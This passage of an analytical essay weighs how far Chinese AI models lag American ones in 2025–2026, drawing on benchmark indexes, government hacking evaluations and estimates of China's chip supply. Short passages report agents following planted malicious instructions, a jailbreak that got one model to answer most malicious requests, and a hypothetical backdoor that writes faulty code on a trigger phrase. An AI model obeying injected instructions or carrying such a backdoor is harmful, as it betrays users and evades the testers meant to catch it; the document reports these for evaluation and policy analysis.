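The remaining month is within the margin of error. Epoch's 90 percent interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which at 14 points a year is 6 to 9½ months. The 14-point rate comes from a later version of the index. It also assumes a straight line through almost two years of models, while the frontier moved in jumps. Epoch compares the eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

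The 5 percent rule measures how far back one must go to find a closed model that was not clearly better. This is a reasonable measure, but it shortens the measured lag when the evidence is poorer. With fewer benchmark results, the scores are less certain, so fewer of the older closed models count as "clearly better" and the open model seems to catch up without having improved. Four months is therefore best read as the low end of a range. It also doesn't show that China has almost halved the lag from Epoch's seven-month average, because Epoch used a stricter rule for that figure.

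Epoch gives two reasons why even the longer figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. And the index includes only models that outsiders have been able to test, so it omits any that American companies have not released.

### CAISI's motives and a rival index

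*China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder's news report on the DeepSeek evaluation, notes that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and outsiders cannot inspect one of the tests on which DeepSeek did worst. These are good reasons to check CAISI's findings against another source. Epoch's index agrees with CAISI on the level of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

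The Decoder also objected that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the American and Chinese trend lines widening, whereas an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. A steady gap is compatible with CAISI's main finding of an eight-month lag, but the index is a reason not to treat the widening as settled.

The two charts could also differ because they use different units. The Artificial Analysis index runs from 0 to 100, and the same difference in points can correspond to quite different odds. If the index were the percentage of tasks solved, a model scoring 55 would have about 1.5 times the odds of solving a task that a model scoring 45 has, but a model scoring 95 would have more than three times the odds of one scoring 85. A constant ten-point gap can therefore grow in CAISI's units as scores approach 100, or shrink as they rise from near 0.

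Scaling01's more basic complaint is that Artificial Analysis sets the weights of its tests by hand and ignores how hard each one is. Tests of AI agents and of short programming jobs make up 58 percent of the total. Scaling01 considers the index a fair guide to everyday usefulness but not to general capability. The choice of index greatly affects the estimated lag. For Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, scaling01's trend lines put it at about three months on the Artificial Analysis index and about six on Epoch's.

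## Whether the US–China gap closed or widened in 2025 and 2026

According to the headline of the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), published in September, China is closing the technology gap with the United States. Ten weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. On general tests, the best Chinese models did come closer to the American frontier during 2026, and the lag probably shortened by a couple of months. The American lead stayed large on harder software and hacking tasks. No measurement yet confirms Ahmed's forecast.

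Two findings from 2026 are especially far apart. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a July assessment by British and American government testers, found that a leading Chinese model scored less than half as much as the best American ones at turning software flaws into attacks. In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the American lead at 3 percent, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). The latest entry in the table below, from 4 December, is EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

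| Date | Claim | Who made it | Measure and what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 about level with OpenAI's o1, then four months old in preview | DeepSeek | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose |
| September 2025 | Best American model solves over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek V3.1; no lag given | CAISI | 19 benchmarks, including cost and security |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking second in the world | Artificial Analysis | Combined score on several benchmarks |
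| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking a modest improvement on V3.1; no lag given | CAISI | Eight benchmarks in four fields |
| Spring 2026 | American lead of 2.7% | Stanford HAI | Votes by visitors to Arena |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields |
| May and June 2026 | American lead of 9%, then 6% | Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench scores |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 six months behind overall, four in hacking | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in four fields |
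| July 2026 | Kimi K3 at 32.2%, leading American models at 76.2% on average | UK AISI and CAISI | Building attacks from 41 known flaws |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 level at finding flaws, behind at exploiting them | Z.ai | Two hacking benchmarks |
| After August 2026 | GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind | Epoch AI | Combined hacking score |
| October 2026 | American lead of 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench scores |
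| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 | Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of general ability |
| November 2026 | Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind | Ahmed | Forecast |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leaders | EconoTimes | Artificial Analysis's index |

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed in September 2024, so the lag seemed to be about four months.

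CAISI's later tests showed how much the gap depended on the task. On MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in many languages, R1 scored 83 percent, about a point below Anthropic's Opus 4, which was four months newer. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models repair real software, R1 scored 25 percent and Opus 4 scored 67. Someone who only asked the two models questions might have missed a difference that a programmer using them for real work would have noticed.

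DeepSeek improved quickly at that work, and by late summer its V3.1 model scored 55 percent on the same software test. When CAISI published its evaluation in September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". That was fair for software and hacking, but V3.1 was within a point of GPT-5 on one of CAISI's two general knowledge tests.

In November Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which Artificial Analysis ranked behind only GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). CAISI's assessment was less favorable. In its tests, K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93 percent to 92, but scored 40 percent on the hacking benchmark Cybench against GPT-5's 74. It also scored below Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, on all three software and hacking benchmarks, so China was at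 least five months behind on this kind of work.

### The case that the gap closed in 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence takes its scores from LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's measure of the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. It reached 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. That model scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Bloomberg's October report measured the fall from 15 percent in early 2026, the top of the earlier range, which makes the fall look somewhat steeper.

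LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100, so a percentage difference means more there than on Arena, whose scale has no true zero. But a leader close to 100 has little room to pull away, and the gap could shrink for that reason alone. A rough calculation suggests that Chinese models also came closer on the skills that LiveBench tests. If the best American model scored 80 early in the year, a gap of 15 percent would put the best Chinese model at 68. The Chinese model would then have missed 32 points to the American model's 20, or 60 percent more. In September DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points to Anthropic's 16.6, only 14 percent more.

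Still, only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, with V4.1 Flash in sixth place. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst who wrote the report, cautioned that such rankings change. But the improvement did not depend on one company. China Daily noted that Artificial Analysis rated some models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) above DeepSeek's.

CAISI's estimates of the Chinese lag also shortened, although its spring chart had shown the American and Chinese trend lines moving apart. In May it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with an American model eight months older. In July it matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months. The shorter lag is based on small differences in scores. The two Chinese models scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks used for both. The exception was a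 set of hacking challenges, on which GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and V4 Pro scored 32 percent, though CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample.

Chinese models did better by usage than any of these tests would suggest. In the 30 days to early October, V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. That was more than any other model there. Developers choose partly on price, though, so this shows that the model was good value, not necessarily that it was the most capable.

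### Where the gap closed and where it did not

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V3.1 in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026 have four benchmarks in common. On each benchmark, the table compares V3.1 with the better of GPT-5 and Opus 4, and GLM-5.2 with the better of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Subject | 2025: American, Chinese | Lead | 2026: American, Chinese | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
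| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9, 77.6 | 14.3 | 100.0, 98.6 | 1.4 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8, 86.2 | 5.6 | 98.7, 97.8 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9, 79.3 | 7.6 | 95.5, 91.4 | 4.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 66.7, 54.8 | 11.9 | 87.1, 75.3 | 11.8 |

The American lead on mathematics tests nearly vanished, partly because the American models were already scoring close to the maximum. These tests can no longer show whether a difference remains on harder problems.

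On SWE-Bench Verified, the US lead stayed at 12 percentage points, but the Chinese model went from failing about a third more often than the American one to failing nearly twice as often. V3.1 failed on 45 percent of the tasks and Opus 4 on 33 percent, while the newer GLM-5.2 failed on 25 percent and Opus 4.8 on 13 percent. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

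Bloomberg Intelligence and CAISI could both be right about the summer of 2026, because the average gap across many kinds of questions can be small and shrinking while the gap on long programming tasks stays wide.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and hacking

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 scored higher than Moonshot's earlier K2.6 while using 21 percent fewer output tokens. K3 also immediately took first place in a web development ranking in which developers choose between two models' work, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 did real work.

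A week later the British and American institutes published their hacking results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for partial progress. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious result, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

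The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable models finished it six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders, so real networks should be harder to attack.

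The institutes plotted K3's overall hacking score against those of earlier models, but it is less certain than the others because it rests on ExploitBench alone. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern one piece of software, so a model that does badly on them could do better elsewhere. The network test supports the ExploitBench result but did not count towards the score. The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which the public cannot do, while K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The difference between the models may therefore be smaller for a criminal choosing between the public versions.

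A 44-point gap does not translate directly into months. In CAISI's tests earlier that month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the best American score on ExploitBench, 57 percent, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in late April, scored 41 percent. If the two sets of results are comparable, K3 did worse than a model almost three months older, so it lagged by at least that long on this benchmark. The comparison is approximate, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's tests and 24.4 percent in the joint ones.

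In August, three weeks after the joint assessment, Axios published *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The article was about a different model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, though its headline seemed to contradict the assessment. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety.

Whether GLM-5.3 was "nearly as good" depends on the task. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at detecting vulnerabilities on the CyberGym benchmark, about the same as Anthropic's Mythos 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). On ExploitBench it scored 54.4 percent, well below Mythos 5's 78.0.

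That is still a large gain over K3 and GLM-5.2, though Z.ai had an obvious interest in reporting one. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute later found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code. This is consistent with Z.ai's figure of 54.4 percent, which is about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's score in the British and American tests. NIST also lists GLM-5.3 among the models CAISI has evaluated. In Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI still put the model six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking overall.

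### Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and December

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, fourteen weeks after K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model 55 points and ranked it fourth. Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, reported that this was eleven points more than K3 and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, pointed out that the score also put Moonshot ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

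By 4 December K3.1 Pro had only 46 or 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, eight or nine fewer than six weeks earlier. A finished model does not get worse, so the drop must come from how Artificial Analysis tests and scores models, most likely another revision of the index. K3.1 Pro's deficit to the leading closed models grew from three points to 11 or 12 over the same six weeks, but because of the scoring change this is not good evidence that the gap widened.

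Artificial Analysis often revises its index. In its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67 in November 2025, but the newer Kimi K2.6 scored 54 the following April. The version of the index in its *GLM-5.3 (max)* included Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and other command-line work, in August. By October, Terminal-Bench 4.0 had replaced it. Harder tests can reveal differences between models that easier ones hid. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 88 percent on version 2.1 and 28 percent on version 3.0. A revision could therefore widen the measured gap without any change in the models, though new American releases would widen it too. The overall scores do not show how much each contributed.

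Another measure, the Progress Index, gives a short lag for the same model. EconoTimes reports that K3.1 Pro matched an American model, which it does not name, within 93 days. The index began only in late October, so it has little track record. On the same index, Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so lags of several months evidently exist between American companies too.

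### The delays forecast in November 2026

The strongest case for a widening gap is about the future. Ahmed says Chinese developers may fall behind because of American export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. EconoTimes reported on 28 November that limits on advanced computing could slow two leading developers, delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, until 2027 and lengthening the interval between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve or longer.

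These are forecasts, as the words "may" and "could" indicate, and nobody has measured a nine-month lag in the models of late 2026. A lag of that length would be a serious setback compared with the 93 days reported for K3.1 Pro, but it would not be unusual. It would be one month longer than CAISI's May estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Epoch's estimates since 2023 have ranged from four months to 14.

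A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag, because the lag grows until the next model appears. If each new Moonshot model is four months behind the American frontier at its release, and no other Chinese developer does better, the lag averages seven months with a release every six months and ten months with a release every twelve. But DeepSeek, Alibaba or another company may release a model in between, so delays at two companies would not necessarily delay China as a whole by as much.

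The forecast also relies partly on the kind of argument that misled Eric Schmidt in 2023, when he inferred from China's chip shortage that the country was two to three years behind. A late model is more direct evidence of a lag than a chip shortage is. But if GLM-5.5 slips from November to January, it will be only two months late, and it could be good enough to make up for the delay.

### What is still in dispute

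Differences in measure, task, date and model explain most of these disagreements, but not the one about hacking. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026, a lag of about four months. Epoch put GLM-5.3, released in August, six to seven months behind, level with the American models of January or February. GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at building attacks, so it should have matched a later American model than GLM-5.2 did. The two organisations must be weighting different hacking skills, and neither result is clearly the better guide.

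It is also uncertain whether the overall lag grew during 2025. DeepSeek's claim for R1 implied a lag of four months and CAISI's result for V4 Pro was eight, but the difference may come from the tests, which DeepSeek chose for R1 and CAISI chose for V4 Pro. CAISI gave no lag in months for V3.1 or K2 Thinking, so it has no 2025 figures of its own to compare.

The evidence for 2026 is somewhat better. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. On Epoch's index, trend lines put Kimi K2.6 nearly eight months behind in April and Kimi K3 about six months behind in July. Both measures suggest that the lag shortened by about two months between spring and summer, although the margins of error are wide enough that it may hardly have changed. For the autumn there are only Bloomberg's percentages, the new Progress Index and the changing scores from Artificial Analysis,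 which are too different from one another to show whether the narrowing continued.

Late releases alone will not settle whether the gap closed or widened, because a developer may hold back a finished model. On 4 December, EconoTimes described a document attributed to DeepSeek that sets three release tiers based on how a model compares with the strongest open-weight model and with the world's frontier systems.

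## What each side can observe of the other's AI

Corona satellites settled the missile gap because enough photographs could show which launchers the Soviets had and that there were no others. No single source can both show what AI systems China has and rule out others. Analysts can download Chinese models or pay to query them, and testing them gives good evidence about the models that developers release. Analysts can also count chips, photograph data centres, read company records and talk to insiders. These methods give clues about unreleased models, but no reliable measure of how capable they are.

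In July 2026, after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Scaling01's trend lines gave a longer estimate of three to six months for Kimi K3. Chow's article compared only released models and appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the rivalry at the think tank AEI, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

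### Testing released models

Testers who download a Chinese open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3, can ask it as many questions as they like and keep the questions secret. Others can repeat the test and check the result without a security clearance. This is the main advantage over the 1950s, when few Americans could see the U-2 photographs and so the public argued about Soviet missiles without the best evidence.

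Tests can reveal weaknesses as well as skills. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, which words a request to get around a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

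A published model may carry traces of the hardware used to develop it. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" in Chinese models of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Such traces could show that a developer used restricted chips, but not how many it used or whether it smuggled them or rented them abroad.

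But a test shows only the behaviour it provokes. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. A developer could, for example, train a model to write faulty code only when a certain phrase appears. Testers who don't know the phrase would probably find nothing, and they cannot try every phrase. They face the same difficulty as the analysts who had to prove that there were no more Soviet launchers.

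Testing a model through paid access is weaker than testing a downloaded copy. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and may record the questions, which would expose a secret benchmark. It can also change the model without telling anyone, or close the tester's account. Outside testers usually cannot switch off the model's safeguards. Chinese analysts face these limits with nearly all the best American models, while American analysts face them only with Chinese models whose parameters are private.

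### Unreleased models

Neither kind of test can be run on a model that its developer has not released. Human sources sometimes provide information about such models, as Penkovsky did about Soviet missiles. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all.

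"Far more powerful" is not a measurement, and people who want their employers to slow down have a reason to stress how powerful the models are. What the models have done is firmer evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof shows the least the model could do in mathematics, but not how far ahead it was in other subjects.

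Withholding models can make the public gap smaller than the real one. Let *A* be the score of the best released American model and *C* the score of the best released Chinese one. Let *a* and *c* be the number of points by which each side's best unreleased model beats its best released one. The public gap is *A* − *C*, and the real gap is

(*A* + *a*) − (*C* + *c*) = (*A* − *C*) + (*a* − *c*).

If both sides hold back equally, the public gap is accurate. If the Americans hold back more, it is too small.

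Suppose American models are seven points ahead, both sides gain 14 points a year, and both release their best models. American companies then stop releasing models for six months but keep training them. During those six months, Chinese developers gain seven points and match the best public American model. Public rankings would show the two sides level, but the real gap would still be seven points, or it might be wider, because Chinese developers cannot distil a model they have no access to.

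Chinese developers also seem to hold models back. Z.ai kept the parameters of GLM-5.3 private for two weeks, and the document attributed to DeepSeek in December sets out conditions for releasing a model. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months. If that delay is typical, *a* is larger than *c*, and the American lead is larger than the public tests indicate. But outsiders know about the delay because Z.ai disclosed it, and another company could secretly hold back a stronger model for longer.

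Military systems are even harder to observe. One House Homeland Security Committee annex covers Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Another is classified, so Congress has evidence that the public cannot assess. The military papers and patents that Reuters reviewed show what Chinese researchers have tried, but not what the armed forces use or how well it works.

### Estimates of China's compute

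Compute is a useful second indicator because even a secret model needs chips. Analysts count different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips China has bought legally, smuggled in, made itself or rented in foreign data centres. A Korean news report, *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), gives a later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers only smuggling.

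The table gives all figures in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Source of compute | ChinaTalk | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | – |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (193,500–1,345,000) | Epoch AI: 660,000 by the end of 2025 (290,000–1.6 million); Institute for Progress: about 1 million at the end of 2026 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 (560,000–1,100,000) | – |
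| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 (600,000–1,800,000) | Institute for Progress: about 1 million at the end of 2026 |
| Total | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | Institute for Progress: 4.6 million at the end of 2026 |

In a second article, ChinaTalk estimated the compute China would need for the AI work it does and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers worked independently, so their agreement is somewhat reassuring, although the second admitted to a good deal of guesswork. The first was confident of the total only to within a factor of ten, which is much wider than the printed range.

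#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. These documented cases make up a large fraction of its central estimate, though more than half is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The Air Force also assumed that there were missiles it had not detected, but it forecast hundreds of launchers when it had not found a single deployed one.

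Estimates of this kind depend heavily on which smugglers get caught. ChinaTalk first estimated 240,000 for 2025, the median of 200,000 simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random from an assigned range. Then news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Super Micro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30 percent, to 312,000.

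Customs records are a separate source of evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such mismatches can have innocent causes, but those causes can't easily explain a gap this large. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined similar trade data with corporate and Chinese government records and traced some restricted chips to university purchases.

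Even the seller can struggle to account for its chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told American officials or reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

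On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had long denied such smuggling. Because Nvidia had good reason to keep denying it, the admission is strong evidence that smuggling happens, but it does little to narrow the estimates of how much.

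The day after the hearing, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) repeated their claim in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.3 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.2 million chips. Many would be newer models, each equivalent to more than one H100, so the claimed total is near or above the top of Epoch AI's range, though it covers almost a year more than Epoch's estimate.

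#### Rented and Chinese-made chips

Until recently, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres without breaking American law. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US government agency was still mapping these rentals in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3.

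In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*). Foreign data centres now need a licence to rent a Chinese company more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute, and existing suppliers have until February 2027 to get one or stop, according to 정. Washington should learn from the applications who rents what from the companies that apply, but the rule also gives other suppliers a reason to hide their customers.

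Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so Huawei's output would equal about 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations wants to keep the export controls, which gave it a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but it deliberately assumed a very high output of two million Huawei chips in 2026. It still found that they would provide only about 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power.

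### Satellite images and company records

Satellite photographs of data centres are the closest thing to Corona's pictures of launch sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses purchased images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power its computers could use. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and estimated how much heat the units could remove. Near-identical buildings in the north of the campus had far fewer cooling towers, so they probably held no powerful AI chips.

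Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that some of the buildings were operating. To convert power into computing capacity, Cottier and Bye used estimates of which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They concluded that three working buildings held about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

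Unlike launchers, which can be counted directly in photographs, chips have to be estimated from the visible cooling equipment and assumptions about what is inside. This is why the top of the range is almost four times the bottom. The photographs also do not show which developer uses the chips or for what.

The images are better at ruling out a huge secret data centre. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's compute. A campus that size would be hard to hide because of the power and cooling it needs. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Chips spread among many ordinary buildings would be much easier to miss. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, enough to fill Horinger 22 times, so most of them must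 be somewhere else.

Company records fill in some of this, though unevenly. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. The biggest tenant does not file annual reports in the United States, and several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. Still, Chinese filings can be revealing. Grunewald describes financing documents that trace banned Nvidia servers in China from an online liquor retailer's subsidiary to a drone distributor that rents the servers to Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the documents.

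Official figures can also be ambiguous. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. An H100 chip performs about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and about two with less precise 8-bit numbers. The official total could therefore be equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s or 0.8 million, depending on which kind of calculation the officials counted.

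### Why chips do not equal capability

American analysts in the 1950s wrongly inferred how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would have from how many its factories could build. Judging a developer's AI models from its chips requires a similar inference. An analyst has to know how many chips each developer controls, how it divides them between training and serving customers, how well the chips work together, and how good the developer's methods are.

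Converting chips to H100-equivalents obscures some of this. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China, with very fast memory but only about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models, but the conversion counts it as about a seventh of an H100. Smuggled chips may be less useful than the conversion suggests, because Nvidia will not repair large clusters of them. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because the data centres are so far away. A reader objected that distance is a minor barrier and that rules on sending Chinese data abroad probably matter more.

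The result depends as much on the choice of indicator as on the choice of benchmark. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, 43 percent of the 56 gigawatts in the United States, but this includes ordinary data centres with few AI chips. ChinaTalk's total for China is 14 percent of all the AI compute that the leading chip designers have sold. Huawei's output in 2026 is about 1 to 2 percent of American output. None of these percentages measures how good Chinese models are. Anthropic far outspent MiniMax and Zhipu on compute in 2025, yet the best Chinese models were only months behind.

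Analysts can still use compute to check claims about secret models. In 1958 Lanphier noticed that a country about to deploy 100 ICBMs should have flown more tests. Similarly, anyone who believes that China has a hidden model far ahead of its public ones should be able to point to enough chips to train it. Chips that developers use to serve customers are available for training only if the developers cut back that service.

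### What Beijing can see

Beijing can learn a lot about American AI, even though it has no open-weight version of Claude or GPT to examine. Chinese developers have had extensive access to American models, including 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. Foreign analysts can photograph American data centres. American companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts, and their employees talk to reporters, so people in Beijing can read about unreleased models in Axios.

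In September 2026 the Associated Press reported on an article by China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, who named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find security flaws and turn them into weapons. Chinese testers would have trouble measuring this danger because, unlike the British and American institutes, they cannot switch off the American models' outer safeguards. A tester using an ordinary account would see a model that refuses many hacking tasks, and could underestimate what it can do without those safeguards.

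Each government can see the other's best released models, but the Americans see China's more clearly because they can download them. Beijing probably has more to read about American internal models than Washington has about Chinese ones, though much of it comes from anonymous employees whose claims Beijing cannot test.

### Verification and the 2026 incident channel

The two governments could reduce the guessing by allowing hardware inspections of the kind Baker suggested for AI treaties. Inspectors inside Horinger could count the chips instead of estimating their number from cooling units. They would also need access to rented and smuggled chips, which ChinaTalk estimates make up about half of China's compute. To learn what the chips had trained, they would need to examine training records as well.

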